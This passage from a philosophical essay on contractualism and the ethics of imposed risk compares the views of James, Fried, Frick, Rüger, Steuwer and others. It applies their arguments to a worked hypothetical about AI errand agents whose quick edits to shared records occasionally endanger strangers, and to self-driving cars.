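She is right that counting more trips cannot by itself make each trip worse. A thousand trips carry a thousand times the danger of one, but also a thousand times the benefit, so the balance is unchanged. James's point survives if we take it to be about who has to discover and manage a risk. A driver cannot learn from one trip that a certain junction is dangerous, and it would be unreasonable to expect each driver to commission a study, but a regulator can study thousands of trips, discover that slower traffic would prevent a death every year, and change the limit. 25 miles an hour is then the right speed for the driver too, so the two standards agree.

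Neither Fried nor James wrote about software, but their disagreement helps show who should answer for an AI agent. Under FAST, each principal's agent can be expected to cause one death every million years. A principal who asks for a change of address has no sensible way to investigate such a risk, and an agent that considers only that errand has little more information. The developer, however, makes one decision for all ten million agents, and having them make the check can be expected to reduce deaths from ten a year to one.

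The developer of a widely used agent is therefore in the same position as the regulator. It can test the agents on many thousands of records, look for patterns in the mistakes and change every agent with a single update. The cost of designing a check may be negligible when divided among ten million users, although the check still delays each of them. The developer cannot excuse itself on the grounds that each errand is almost perfectly safe, because it does not make its decisions one errand at a time. It also cannot excuse itself by not looking at the results, because James asks what the acting party was in a position to know, and a company that could easily have counted the mistakes was in a position to know about them.

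The comparison is limited because a regulator answers to the public, while a developer answers mainly to its customers and owners, who gain from quick errands. A developer may also see the changes its agents make but never learn that an ambulance went to the wrong street. If ten companies each supplied a million of the agents, each could expect its own agents to cause about one death a year, and perhaps only a public authority would notice all ten deaths. So developers share the regulator's responsibility for finding out about such harms, but that doesn't give them the regulator's authority to decide how much risk strangers must accept.

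### How far James escapes

Whether James avoids the second half of the dilemma depends on how the risks are distributed. If everyone has the same prospects under a policy, and each of *n* people can expect a gain of *g*, the total expected gain is *n* times *g*, which is positive exactly when *g* is. A contractualist who considers one person's prospects and an economist who adds up everyone's will then always agree on whether the policy is better than nothing, and on which of two such policies is better. Fried predicted this result, and thought that most accidental harms were of this kind. The errand example, in which everyone has an agent, is one of them.

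James could answer that his reasons still differ from the economist's. He permits fluoridation because it is a good prospect for each resident, while the economist permits it because the total benefits exceed the total harms. Fried accepts that such a difference can be important, but she was asking for a different decision rule. By that standard, James has not escaped her dilemma in cases where risks and benefits fall equally on everyone.

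James does better where risks fall unequally, as the choice between 20 deaths and 11 showed. Fried grants that ex ante views which are sensitive to distribution offer a real and desirable alternative to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Her example is a toxic waste dump beside a poor town, Poorville. Putting the dump there may produce the best overall result because land is already cheap, but the residents would bear most of the danger and receive no more than their share of the benefit. Fried would sometimes give such people a veto. She doubts that contractualists would do so often, because many public works concentrate risks on some group, and giving every such group a veto would bring back moral gridlock.

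James doesn't need to give anyone a veto. On the ex ante view, a slightly higher risk produces only a slight complaint, which can lose to a passenger's much greater interest in travelling. That would avoid gridlock over Jeb's farm. But strictly comparing one person with another can permit too much risk. Suppose that only one man ever flies, for pleasure, and that he flies so much that each of ten million people on the ground has a one in a million chance of dying. His interest in flying may well outweigh any one person's tiny risk. If numbers never count, he may keep flying even though ten people will probably die, which a cost-benefit analysis would not allow.

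James could avoid this result, because he allows numbers to count in some institutional settings, where officials may give smaller benefits to many people instead of a much larger one to a single person. But the more he relies on this, the closer he comes to the method he wanted to distinguish from his own. He gives no formula for deciding when totals matter. He argues that cost-benefit analysis needs moral judgement too, and that a rule with a definite answer and no moral justification is no better than tossing a coin. That is a reasonable reply to the demand for a formula, but it doesn't answer Fried's question about the stadium, which is whether the city should spend $10 million or $20 million.

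Others have tried to answer Fried without choosing James's side. Fried had called cost-benefit analysis "the only game in town" for setting standards of care. Keating took up the phrase in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018), in discussing laws that require companies to reduce a risk as far as is feasible. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner had argued that such laws have no defensible basis in any moral theory. In *Between absolutism and efficiency* (2019), Keating argues that safety and feasibility standards are rationally justifiable alternatives to cost-benefit analysis. A feasibility standard could require the check in CAREFUL because agents can make it and still be useful, without anyone putting a price on the lives it saves. Somebody would still have to decide how much delay makes an agent useless. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the other side of the dilemma,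 arguing that ex post contractualism remains a live option.

Fried expected unequal risks to matter only rarely, because we usually can't tell in advance whose prospects are worse than average. This is less true of loyal agents, because a developer can know before any accident that some people have no agent. If a check would hardly burden principals, these people have a valid complaint against FAST even though it benefits people on average.

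## 2015: Frick's case for judging risks by each person's prospects

James left much to judgement in deciding how strong a complaint someone without an agent has. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, offered a more definite method. We work out how each policy affects each person's expected well-being, treat any shortfall as that person's complaint, and choose the policy whose strongest complaint is weakest. Frick's best-known argument for this method concerns a choice between vaccines.

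### Three vaccines

A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's three options:

| Vaccine | Effect on the children | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs | None |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, whatever happens to the others | About 1,000 |
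| 3 | 999,000 children escape unharmed, but the vaccine does nothing for 1,000 children with a certain genotype, and we know who they are | 1,000 |

Frick calls the children who die under Vaccine 2 "luckless" and those who die under Vaccine 3 "doomed".

Choosing between Vaccines 1 and 3 involves no risk, because we know what will happen to every child. Suppose life with one paralysed leg is worth 8 on the scale used for the errand example. A doomed child then loses 8 if we choose Vaccine 3. Rüger points out that the loss is 8 rather than 10 because the child would otherwise have lived with a paralysed leg. Each of the other children loses only 2 if we choose Vaccine 1. Ex ante and ex post contractualists therefore agree on Vaccine 1.

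Ex ante and ex post contractualists disagree about the choice between Vaccines 1 and 2. With a million children, Vaccine 2 is practically certain to fail at least one of them. An ex post contractualist gives that child's complaint its full weight of 8, which again exceeds 2, and must therefore choose Vaccine 1 and leave a million children each with only one working leg.

An ex post contractualist would probably also be indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3, since about a thousand children die either way. Frick thinks this overlooks the difference between knowing that someone will die, as we do with Vaccine 2, and Vaccine 3, where "there is someone whom we know will die". When we choose Vaccine 3, we know that it will do nothing for those particular children. With Vaccine 2, the children who die had the same excellent chance of surviving as everyone else.

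### One child at a time

Suppose that only one child, Ann, is ill, and that her doctor cares only about what is best for her. Vaccine 1 gives her a life worth 8. Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0, or 9.99, so the doctor should choose Vaccine 2. These figures are Rüger's, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. Vaccine 2 is better for Ann as long as the paralysis would reduce the value of her life by more than 0.01, or a thousandth.

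Suppose a second child, Ben, has the same illness and the same odds. His dose makes no difference to Ann's chances, so the doctor should choose Vaccine 2 for him too. In his argument from the single-person case, Frick treats the whole programme as a million gambles of this kind. If Vaccine 2 gives each child the better prospect, then choosing Vaccine 1 for everyone gives every child a worse prospect than we could have given them. If we choose Vaccine 2, we can tell the parents of an unlucky child that we chose what was best for that child on the evidence we had, which we couldn't tell any parent if we chose Vaccine 1.

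Frick concludes that contractualists should accept the ex ante Pareto principle, which Harsanyi had assumed in his aggregation theorem. Frick reaches this conclusion by asking what we could say to each child, without adding up benefits and harms across children.

Anyone who rejects this reasoning has to explain where it goes wrong between one child and a million. A doctor who gave Vaccine 2 to ten patients would probably never see a death, while a health ministry that gave it to a million would expect a thousand deaths. If the doctor may use Vaccine 2 and the ministry may not, Ann's treatment depends on how many other children the same people are treating, although those children have no effect on her odds. An ex post contractualist could avoid this by judging the general principle, as we did with the village whose agents skip the check. But then even a doctor with a single patient would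 have to let that patient lose the use of a leg because of deaths that her treatment does nothing to cause.

Rüger rejects Frick's conclusion but admits he finds the argument "very seductive". His main objection concerns victims whose fate is already fixed when we choose, although nobody knows who they are. An example is a vaccine that is certain to fail a thousand children whose test results we have lost.

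Frick's argument persuaded Scanlon, at least in part. Alex Voorhoeve had proposed an example that seemed to count against Scanlon's account of responsibility. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) answered that the problem lay in how contractualism dealt with risk, and that we should "sometimes" consider a risk of harm ex ante rather than ex post. He credited an early version of Frick's article, which came out two years later. Because he said only "sometimes", Scanlon did not fully adopt Frick's view. He could still judge some practices by what happens to their victims, perhaps including the forced medical experiments that first made him refuse to discount harms by their probability.

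### Quick errands when everyone has an agent

Applying Frick's method to the errand example extends it, since he was not writing about AI agents. Under FAST, each person gains 0.001 a year and has an expected loss of 0.00001, so the net gain is 0.00099. FAST therefore gives every person a better prospect than NO RISK, and on Frick's view that is enough to prefer it. The basic ex post view led to the opposite conclusion.

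The comparison with vaccines is imperfect. Ann's dose endangers only Ann, so her doctor can choose for her without involving anyone else, but when her agent changes a shared record, she gets the benefit and strangers bear the risk. We therefore cannot split FAST into ten million separate gambles that each affect only one person. The arrangement as a whole is in everyone's interest, but Frick has a separate test for whether this justifies each errand.

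CAREFUL costs each principal *c* a year and reduces the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000,000, an expected loss of 0.000001. Each person's net gain is then 0.001 − *c* − 0.000001, or 0.000999 − *c*. This is more than FAST's 0.00099 only if *c* is less than 0.000009, so when everyone has an agent, the agents must make the check if it costs each principal less than that.

Suppose that 10 stands for eighty years in full health and that every minute of them is worth the same. Then 0.000009 is worth about 38 minutes. The agents must make the check if it burdens each principal by less than the equivalent of 38 minutes of healthy life a year, or about six seconds a day. This limit may allow checks that take much longer than six seconds, because a principal can do something else while the agent works.

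An economist would draw the line in the same place. The check saves nine lives a year, worth 90 in total, or 0.000009 for each of ten million people. Fried predicted this agreement for risks that fall equally on everyone. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, accepts it too, although he thinks regulators should generally be more cautious than cost-benefit analysts. In his example, a permitted level of pollution gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer, but each can expect to gain overall from the industry that causes it. He sees no ex ante objection to the pollution, even though it will probably kill two people.

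### When a million people have no agent

Suppose instead that one million of the ten million people have no agent. Assume for simplicity that the remaining nine million people's agents run slightly more errands in total, so that everybody's risk stays the same, and that each principal's gain remains 0.001. FAST now improves the prospects of nine million people and worsens those of a million. Frick calls such cases "competitive at the ex ante stage" because people's interests conflict before anyone knows the outcome.

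The ex ante Pareto principle no longer applies, because neither FAST nor NO RISK is better for everyone. We have to compare complaints instead:

- Under FAST, a person without an agent gains nothing and has an expected loss of 0.00001.
- Under NO RISK, a principal misses a net gain of 0.00099.

The principal's complaint is 99 times as strong, so FAST still beats NO RISK. The people without agents bear a risk for other people's convenience without benefiting, but their objections fail because each of them has too little at stake. Endörfer reports the same ex ante verdict on air travel when passengers and the people under the flight paths are entirely separate groups.

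People without agents do better when the alternative is CAREFUL. The check reduces each person's expected loss from 0.00001 to 0.000001, so each has a complaint of 0.000009 against FAST. A principal gains the same 0.000009 in safety but loses *c* because of the check, so a principal's complaint against CAREFUL is *c* − 0.000009. The agents must make the check if the principal's complaint is weaker, which is the case when *c* is less than 0.000018. This limit is twice what it was when everyone had an agent.

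| Yearly cost of the check to each principal | What a principal wants | What a person without an agent wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.000009 | CAREFUL | CAREFUL | CAREFUL |
| 0.000009 to 0.000018 | FAST | CAREFUL, with the stronger complaint | CAREFUL |
| More than 0.000018 | FAST, with the stronger complaint | CAREFUL | FAST |

Principals must now accept a check that takes up to about 76 minutes of healthy life a year from each of them. The check still saves lives worth 90 in total, and only nine million people bear the burden, so cost-benefit analysis would support it up to a burden of 0.00001 each. When the burden is between 0.00001 and 0.000018 each, Frick's method requires a precaution that takes more in total than it saves. This supports James's claim that ex ante contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis when risks and benefits fall unequally.

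The subtitle of Frick's article is "How to count the numbers without aggregating". On his view, the number of agents matters because it affects each person's prospects. If three times as many agents were changing the same records, each stranger would face about three times the risk and have a complaint three times as strong. But the number of people who share a complaint does not make it stronger. One person without an agent would raise the limit from 0.000009 to 0.000018, and several million more would not raise it further.

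That is good for people without agents while they are a minority. Suppose instead that only one million people have agents and nine million do not, with the risk to each person unchanged. The check would again save nine lives, worth 90, but only a million people would pay for it, so an economist would require it up to a cost of 0.00009 each. Frick's limit would still be 0.000018. If the check cost each principal 0.00005, it would save nine lives for a total cost equal to the value of five, yet Frick's method would allow the agents to skip it. With these figures, ex ante contractualism is more protective than cost-benefit analysis when more than half the population has agents, and less protective when fewer than half do. The comparison therefore depends on how many people actually have agents, and the deployment figures come later.

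### Should anyone have to lose?

Morgan-Knapp would not let FAST go ahead just because the principals have the stronger complaint. In his view, governments should allow a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. His example is drilling for shale gas near his own home. He would not sell drilling rights, and his land is too small for a gas company to want, but he would bear some risk to his health and prosperity. The companies and their customers might gain more than the neighbours lost. He doubts that this gives him a reason to accept the drilling, since contractualists set out to explain what is wrong with harming some people to benefit others.

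By this standard FAST is impermissible, because each person without an agent has an expected loss of 0.00001. CAREFUL is also impermissible, because it still leaves each of them with an expected loss of 0.000001. No check is perfect, and a rule that gave a veto to everyone with a small expected loss would stop nearly all industry.

One way to soften the rule is to ask, as Sven Ove Hansson proposed, whether each person benefits from a whole sector, such as transport or health care, rather than from a single activity. Morgan-Knapp replies that some Amish people expect to lose even from transport as a whole. The proposal might do better with AI agents. If agents take over most paperwork, people who still go to an office in person might find shorter queues, and a benefit worth only 1 per cent of what each principal gains would cancel their expected loss. But someone would have to show that the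 queues were shorter.

Morgan-Knapp's own answer is to change who gets the benefits. Regulators can begin by demanding more safety than a cost-benefit analyst would. A stronger casing makes a gas well more expensive, and an analyst would weigh that expense against the leaks it prevents. But if the neighbours get none of the savings from a cheaper well, those savings can't make up for the danger to them. Regulators can then offset any remaining danger with benefits. For example, a tax on air travel could pay for schools or medical care that the Amish use, until living under a flight path was no longer a bad prospect for them.

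The same transfer would take little from each principal in the errand example. A million people lose 0.00001 each under FAST, or 10 in total. Divided among nine million principals, that is about 0.0000011 each, roughly a thousandth of what each gains. Developers might, for instance, pay for staff at public offices who update records for people without agents.

Finding out who was losing would be harder. Morgan-Knapp relies on open hearings, in which vulnerable people or their advocates come forward. People who live beside a proposed gas well are likely to hear about it, but someone without an agent may not know that strangers' agents are editing the register an ambulance will use. He also admits that companies may find it cheapest to place risks on poor people, because an extra dollar usually matters more to them. He replies that poor people would at least not expect to lose from a new risk,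 and would often gain, but he grants that his rule leaves out how they came to be poor.

His rule also has a gap that Frick's comparison can fill. Once the principals have paid for the transfer, nobody expects to be worse off under FAST than under NO RISK. FAST would then satisfy Morgan-Knapp's rule even if a check that cost almost nothing could save nine lives a year. To explain why the agents should still make the check, we have to compare FAST with CAREFUL as well as with NO RISK. The two rules work better together, because Morgan-Knapp's keeps people without agents from being made worse off for other people's convenience, and Frick's requires the developer to take easy precautions even when those people have been compensated.

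### One trapped miner or a hundred future ones

Comparing the strongest complaints can also lead to more deaths. In another of Frick's examples, a miner called Jones is stuck in a shaft and will die unless we rescue him. We could instead spend the money for the rescue on making the mine safer for the 100 people who will work there in future, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. We can either save Jones or expect to save two of the future workers.

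Frick's argument for saving Jones starts with a choice between two people. If we could either save Ann from certain death or cut Bob's risk of death from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, we should obviously save Ann. Jones has the same claim as Ann, and each of the 100 miners has the same claim as Bob. On the scale used for the vaccines, Jones stands to lose 10 and each of the others 0.2. Jones therefore has the strongest individual claim, and we should save Jones if we may not add the smaller claims together.

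Frick says ex post contractualists have to let Jones die. They expect a death whichever option they choose, so the strongest complaints are equal, and in Scanlon's original theory the number of people affected can break a tie. Frick accuses them of adding people's complaints together without noticing. Nobody would say that Bob's small reduction in risk mattered as much as Ann's life, and Frick sees no reason why it should matter more when 99 other people are in Bob's position.

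Rüger replies that we don't know that two miners will die, because two is only the average. If the accidents are independent, the safety work has about a 27 per cent chance of saving exactly two people and about a 60 per cent chance of saving at least two. He thinks an ex post contractualist can take this uncertainty into account and so might still rescue Jones.

The 60 per cent figure supports Jones less than it may seem to. The remaining 40 per cent consists of a 27 per cent chance that the safety work would save exactly one person, which is a tie, and a 13 per cent chance that it would save nobody. For somebody who cared only about how many people survived, the safety work would therefore be 60 per cent likely to be the better choice and 13 per cent likely to be the worse one. An ex post contractualist who wants to rescue Jones needs a further reason, perhaps that he is certain to die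 if we leave him, while none of the others is certain to die.

Rüger has a better answer to the charge of adding people's losses together. No one experiences the total of a million football fans' disappointments, but when we add up the miners' small chances of death, we are estimating how likely it is that one of them will die, and that person will suffer the whole loss. He contrasts this with spending the money on a lifetime's supply of aspirin for miners who get occasional headaches from the stuffy air. However many miners there were, none of them would suffer more than the headaches.

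Frick presents the case as a defence of giving priority to people we can identify. Rüger thinks it supports only the narrower conclusion that Jones comes first because his claim is the strongest, whether or not we know his name. This matters for software because a developer may know exactly who has no agent. On Frick's reasoning, that knowledge does not strengthen a person's complaint against FAST. The complaint is still 0.00001, because the person's risk is still one in a million.

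### A thousand miners

Suppose that 1,000 people will work in the mine instead of 100. The safety work would then be expected to save 20 of them, with a chance below one in twenty million of saving fewer than two, so Rüger's doubt about the numbers no longer applies. But each miner's claim is still only 0.2, so if we compare claims one by one, we should still rescue Jones. The same would be true with a million miners and 20,000 expected deaths.

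Frick accepts that this "goes too far". He thinks that at some number of expected deaths, which might be higher or lower than 20, we should let Jones die. Because his version of contractualism can't justify this, he proposes "scaling back the ambitions of contractualism as a moral theory" and letting other principles help. The rescue would lead to "a much greater loss of life", which he thinks we may count as a separate reason against it. John (2014) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*. He argued that ex ante contractualism fits many of our intuitions about conflicts between saving the greatest number and saving those most at risk, but may not be able to provide a complete ethics of risk.

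Frick's concession weakens his argument against the ex post view. As Rüger points out, ex post contractualists can use the same principle. They could say that Vaccine 1 minimises the strongest complaint but that paralysing a million children is too great a loss overall, and so choose Vaccine 2. Scanlon had already limited contractualism to what people owe to one another, leaving other parts of morality to other principles. Frick applies other principles to what people owe to one another as well. Rüger worries that a theory is no longer very useful if other principles can override it whenever it gives the wrong answer. That criticism seems fair as long as nobody can say when they should override it.

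In *Contractualism and Justification*, Scanlon (2021) explores a way for contractualism to take the number of people into account. Suppose we can save either five people or a separate group of twenty. The twenty do not have stronger individual reasons than the five, but it may be unreasonable for one of the five to insist on being saved when so many others have equally strong reasons. Scanlon now calls his original reason for excluding numbers "too hasty". He finds it awkward to say instead that saving the five would wrong nobody but would show too little regard for human life. If we could easily save all twenty-five and saved only some of them, those we left behind would have an ordinary contractualist complaint, and it would be odd if saving the five instead of the twenty were wrong in an entirely different way.

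Whether Scanlon's proposal helps in the mine case depends on when we measure the complaints. On the ex post view, about twenty future victims each have as much to lose as Jones, so he might be unreasonable to insist on the rescue. On the ex ante view, a thousand people each have a claim a fiftieth as strong as his. The proposal relies on many people having strong reasons, so it does not settle what to do when many people have weak ones.

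The same difficulty arises in the errand example if the check burdens some principals more than others. Suppose the burden is almost nothing for most people, but for a few whose prescriptions change constantly it is 0.00003 a year, equivalent to about two hours of healthy life. Subtracting their gain in safety leaves each of these few with a complaint of 0.000021 against CAREFUL, which is stronger than anyone's complaint of 0.000009 against FAST. If the developer can't exempt them from the check, then under a strict comparison it would have to adopt FAST and let about nine more people die each year.

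If Frick is right to let the loss of life count separately, the agents should probably make the check in this case, and perhaps also in some cases where the burden on every principal is more than 0.000018. How large the burden can be depends on how many expected deaths it takes to override a stronger individual complaint, which Frick leaves open.

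## 2015 to 2021: whether a policy good for everyone justifies each act under it

Judging policies by people's prospects again raises the problem of the medical lottery, which first led Scanlon to refuse to discount harms. Suppose that a country of ten million people draws ten names a year and forces those people into fatal experiments that save 1,000 other lives a year. The research improves each person's prospects by 0.001, and the risk of becoming a subject reduces them by 0.00001, the same figures as for FAST. Anyone who thinks that better prospects for everyone are enough to justify quick errands must therefore explain why they don't justify the lottery.

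Frick's answer is what he calls the Decomposition Test. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, describes it as a requirement "to always act, in each action, in ways that are justifiable to each". Even if a scheme gave everybody good prospects at the start, each act in it must be justifiable to each person when someone performs it.

The lottery involves adopting the scheme, drawing the names and carrying out the experiments. Nobody has a strong complaint until a name is drawn. If Ann's name is drawn, she will die, and her complaint has a strength of 10. Releasing her would deprive everyone else of what the doctors would have learned from her, perhaps a tenth of the yearly benefit, or 0.0001 each. Her complaint is 100,000 times as strong as any of theirs, so the experiment is wrong, and so is a scheme that cannot work without it. Vaccine 2 passes the test because the doctors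 who give it don't know of any child it will fail, and once the children are vaccinated, nobody has to do anything more to the ones who die.

James draws a similar line in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, but by asking what a rule covers. The ambulance exemption lets a driver run red lights, but it would hardly cover running down a pedestrian whom the driver has seen and could avoid. The exemption also passes Frick's test, since ambulances can save patients without any driver deciding to hit someone. In the lottery, by contrast, doctors decide to cause each death when they already know who the victim is.

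The test doesn't fully explain what is wrong with the lottery. Ann's complaint prevailed because each person on the other side had little to gain. If a hundred patients were already dying and the experiment on Ann would cure them, each of them would have a complaint of 10 too. Most of us would still think the doctors may not seize her. James's point about people's interest in controlling their own bodies would explain why, provided that this interest keeps even the reasons for saving lives from counting. We could then reject the lottery without first dividing it into acts.

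### When the test leaves everyone worse off

A good argument for considering the later acts in advance is that we know before the draw that the experiment will be wrong whichever name comes up. It would be strange to approve of it today only because we haven't read the name yet. This resembles the sure-thing principle in decision theory, that if you would make the same choice whatever you were about to learn, you should make that choice now. A contractualist who considers only prospects approves of the lottery beforehand and condemns it once the draw is over. Frick's test removes this inconsistency by ruling out the lottery from the start.

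This view requires an exception to the ex ante Pareto principle, which Frick relied on when he chose between the vaccines. We must reject the lottery even though it improves everyone's prospects. Few people will regret that when the scheme involves forced experiments, but the exception also affects other schemes.

Steuwer discusses a story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific during the Second World War, a pilot had a one in four chance of surviving the assigned missions. Under a different plan, only half the planes would have flown, carrying more bombs and too little fuel to return. Their pilots would certainly have died, but choosing them by lot would have doubled every pilot's chance of survival. The base rejected the plan.

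Steuwer agrees with the base. Once the commanders have drawn lots, they would be sending particular pilots to certain death, and Steuwer thinks this fails the test. Nir Eyal has suggested that the plan troubles us because the commanders would be killing the pilots themselves instead of leaving it to enemy fire. Steuwer replies that the plan would look no better if saboteurs had left some planes short of fuel and the commanders merely failed to call them back.

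It isn't clear that the test supports the base if we measure complaints as Frick does. A pilot who draws a one-way mission loses the one in four chance of survival that the ordinary missions offered, which is worth 2.5. If the commanders go back to the ordinary missions, each pilot whom the draw spared loses a three in four chance of survival, worth 7.5, so the spared pilots have the stronger complaint even after the draw. To reach Steuwer's verdict, we have to give extra weight to the certainty of death.

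The conflict with the Pareto principle is clearer in an example where a government can protect 1,000 people equally or unequally. If it uses a lottery to choose 250 people who get no protection, everyone's prospects before the draw are better than under equal protection. After the draw, the 250 have a slightly stronger complaint than the other 750, because the unequal plan raises their risk by 2 percentage points, while switching to equal protection would raise the others' risk by about 1.87 points. If the government can still change its mind, the test therefore requires it to protect everyone equally, even though this adds nine expected deaths and the original plan did not involve seizing anyone or sending anyone on a fatal mission.

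Perhaps losing a fair draw weakens a person's complaint, as it seemed to when Ben lost a fair toss to Ann. Steuwer cites John Broome for the same idea. Even a small reduction would justify the government's plan, because 2 and 1.87 are so close, while justifying the medical lottery would take an enormous one. Those verdicts seem right to me, but the test is now less simple, because we need to know how much a fair draw weakens a complaint.

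Kerah Gordon-Solmon's *Should Contractualists Decompose?* (2019) addresses the same problem. Queen's University reports that she draws out contractualism's core ideas to propose a new solution for conflicts with substantial risks and benefits, which contractualism handles less well than other conflicts. Suikkanen seeks an ex post solution. On his "risk-acknowledging" view, people can object to a principle because of what it did to them, and the risks they had to live with also count. Ann can then object to the lottery as the person it killed, however many acts it contains. He argues that the view can still permit ordinary risky policies such as vaccination.

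### Walen: different cases, different measures

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, thinks it is a mistake to measure risk the same way in every case. He looks at the claims people have when someone has to act. Sometimes these claims agree, because anyone who might later have a conflicting claim has a duty to waive it for the sake of the others. Walen would judge such cases ex ante. Where people have no such duty and we know their claims conflict, he would judge ex post.

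The verdict in each case then depends on whether people have a duty to waive their claims. Ann presumably has no duty to give up her body, so we should judge her case ex post, and the experiment is wrong. FAST is less clear. A principal who has enjoyed quick errands for years may owe it to other principals to accept the small risk that their agents create. A person without an agent has received nothing in return, and it is harder to see why they should waive an objection to being killed so that strangers can save time. On Walen's approach, FAST might therefore be permissible where everyone has an agent and wrong where some people have none, whereas Frick's comparison with NO RISK favoured FAST in both situations.

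Walen also distinguishes two things a policymaker might be doing. She may only be affirming that people's individual choices are permissible, in which case she needs no new social perspective on risk. Or she may be regulating to deal with a problem that emerges from those choices, in which case she should assess the regulation as she would any other act of her own, performed at a particular time. The deaths under FAST look like an emergent problem, since no principal could detect them from a few errands. A developer who chooses between FAST and CAREFUL is therefore doing more than respecting its customers' choices.

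### What an agent learns in mid-errand

None of this work concerns AI agents, so what follows extends it to them. If each agent changes shared records 100 times a year, an average change under FAST gains its principal 0.00001 and has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing somebody.

An agent that may act under FAST is about to enter its principal's new address. It sees that doing so will overwrite the entry of a neighbour, Ben, who is seriously ill and often needs an ambulance. If the change were certain to kill Ben, his complaint would be 10, a million times as strong as the principal's. The developer could justify FAST to Ben beforehand because it exposed him to only a tiny risk from agents that didn't know whom they would harm, but that justification doesn't cover an agent that knows it would harm Ben.

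The agent does not need to be certain that the change would kill Ben. The principal loses at most 0.00001 if the agent abandons the change, so Ben has the stronger complaint as soon as his chance of dying from it exceeds one in a million. That is a hundred times the usual danger of a change, but still only a faint suspicion. If the agent can pause and ask the principal to confirm the entry, the principal loses only a tenth as much, and a one in ten million chance is enough.

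We hardly need Frick's test to reach this conclusion, because everyone's prospects are better if agents stop when they notice a likely victim than if they carry on, provided that false alarms are rare. The test matters when stopping would make everyone's prospects worse, as in the medical lottery, but errand agents will seldom be in that position. An exception might be a batch of updates that contains both Ben's faulty address and other people's urgent prescriptions. If the agent could not separate them, cancelling the batch might also kill someone, and the agent would have to consider the deaths that could result from either choice.

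### Agents that do not look

Often an agent could find out whether its next change endangers anyone but doesn't try. If finding out takes time, the choice is again between FAST and CAREFUL, and the agent should check when the burden on each principal is below the limits worked out earlier. In some cases finding out takes no extra time. The register might display the name on an entry before the agent changes it, for example. If half of the fatal mistakes came with such a warning, heeding the warnings would save five people a year and raise each principal's yearly net gain from 0.00099 to 0.000995.

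A developer might nevertheless build agents that ignore the name, either because they finish slightly sooner or because the company would prefer not to know. If we apply Frick's test only at the moment of the change, ignoring the name helps the developer, because an agent's acts pass more easily the less it notices. Here the agent doesn't know that Ben is in danger, so Ben's complaint at that moment is tiny.

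But building the agent was also an act that has to be justifiable. When the developer decided that its agents should ignore the name, every person could complain of an expected loss of 0.000005 a year for almost no benefit. The agent's ignorance can't excuse the developer, who arranged it, even though it may excuse the particular errand.

Privacy is a better reason for not looking. To find out whether Ben was ill, an agent would have to read his medical history, and he might prefer a slightly higher risk to having strangers' software go through it. Comparing a name and date of birth would catch many mistakes and reveal much less. So when we weigh the burdens of a check, we should include those on the third party it protects.

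### Is training one act or a billion?

If ten million agents each change 100 records a year, they make a billion changes. We could regard these as a billion acts, or as the result of the developer's single act of training the agents to behave in a certain way. Neither description is satisfactory by itself.

An automatic version of the medical lottery shows what goes wrong if we count only the training. In this version, an official presses a button, and a machine then selects ten people, captures them and experiments on them. Everyone has good prospects when the official presses the button, and no human being does anything afterwards. If we had to justify only the button press, the automatic lottery would pass Frick's test, although it treats Ann just as the doctors did.

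We can avoid this result by applying the test to the machine's instructions. For each instruction, we imagine the situation that triggers it and ask whether following it there would be justifiable to the people affected. An instruction to experiment on whoever the machine selects fails. An instruction to finish the errand even when the agent knows this will kill someone also fails, whether or not any agent has been in that situation. James imagines a two-stage lottery that decides first whether to execute anybody and then whom. By luck, it has never reached the second stage. People who live under it can still object to what the authorities are prepared to do.

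Developers of online agents also keep making decisions after training, since they can update or withdraw an agent. A developer that learns of a dangerous instruction and leaves it in place therefore can't defend itself by pointing to how good everyone's prospects looked at release.

Comparing complaints one change at a time creates the opposite problem, because no stranger could ever insist on a check. One change exposes each of the ten million people to about a one in a quadrillion chance of death, and delaying the principal by a thousandth of a second would be a greater burden than that. When the developer considers a whole year, however, the risks from a billion changes add up to one in a million for each person, and the earlier limits on the burden of the check apply again.

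Steuwer accuses ex post contractualists of letting the verdict depend on who makes the decision. In Steuwer's example, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless it is neutralised, and the chemical that neutralises it gives each person a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. Each Californian faces the same risk for the same benefit whether the state or a county decides to use the chemical. But among 40 million people a death is more likely than not, so an ex post contractualist might forbid the state to use it. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance of a death is only slightly over 1 per cent, so the county might be free to use it, as might every other county of that size or smaller.

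Ex ante contractualism gives a consistent answer in California because each resident receives both the benefit and the risk. It works less well for errands, which benefit one person and spread the risk over millions of others. The more errands we judge together, the stronger each stranger's complaint becomes compared with the principal's. Developers should therefore justify the whole year's pattern to everyone who bears the risk, and also justify each instruction to the people who would be affected if an agent followed it.

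### Cars that favour their passengers

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent, since engineers decide in advance how a car will treat the people it later detects on the road. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued that programming such cars to minimise the number of victims is in everyone's interest beforehand. If you don't know whether you will be inside the car or in front of it, a policy that reduces deaths improves your odds of surviving. The argument is weaker for people who know something about their position. Someone who usually walks alone will more often be on the side with fewer people.

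*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, describes six online surveys about the kind of car that this argument supports, which would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of people. Participants approved of these cars and wanted others to buy them, but they disapproved of laws that would make them compulsory and preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

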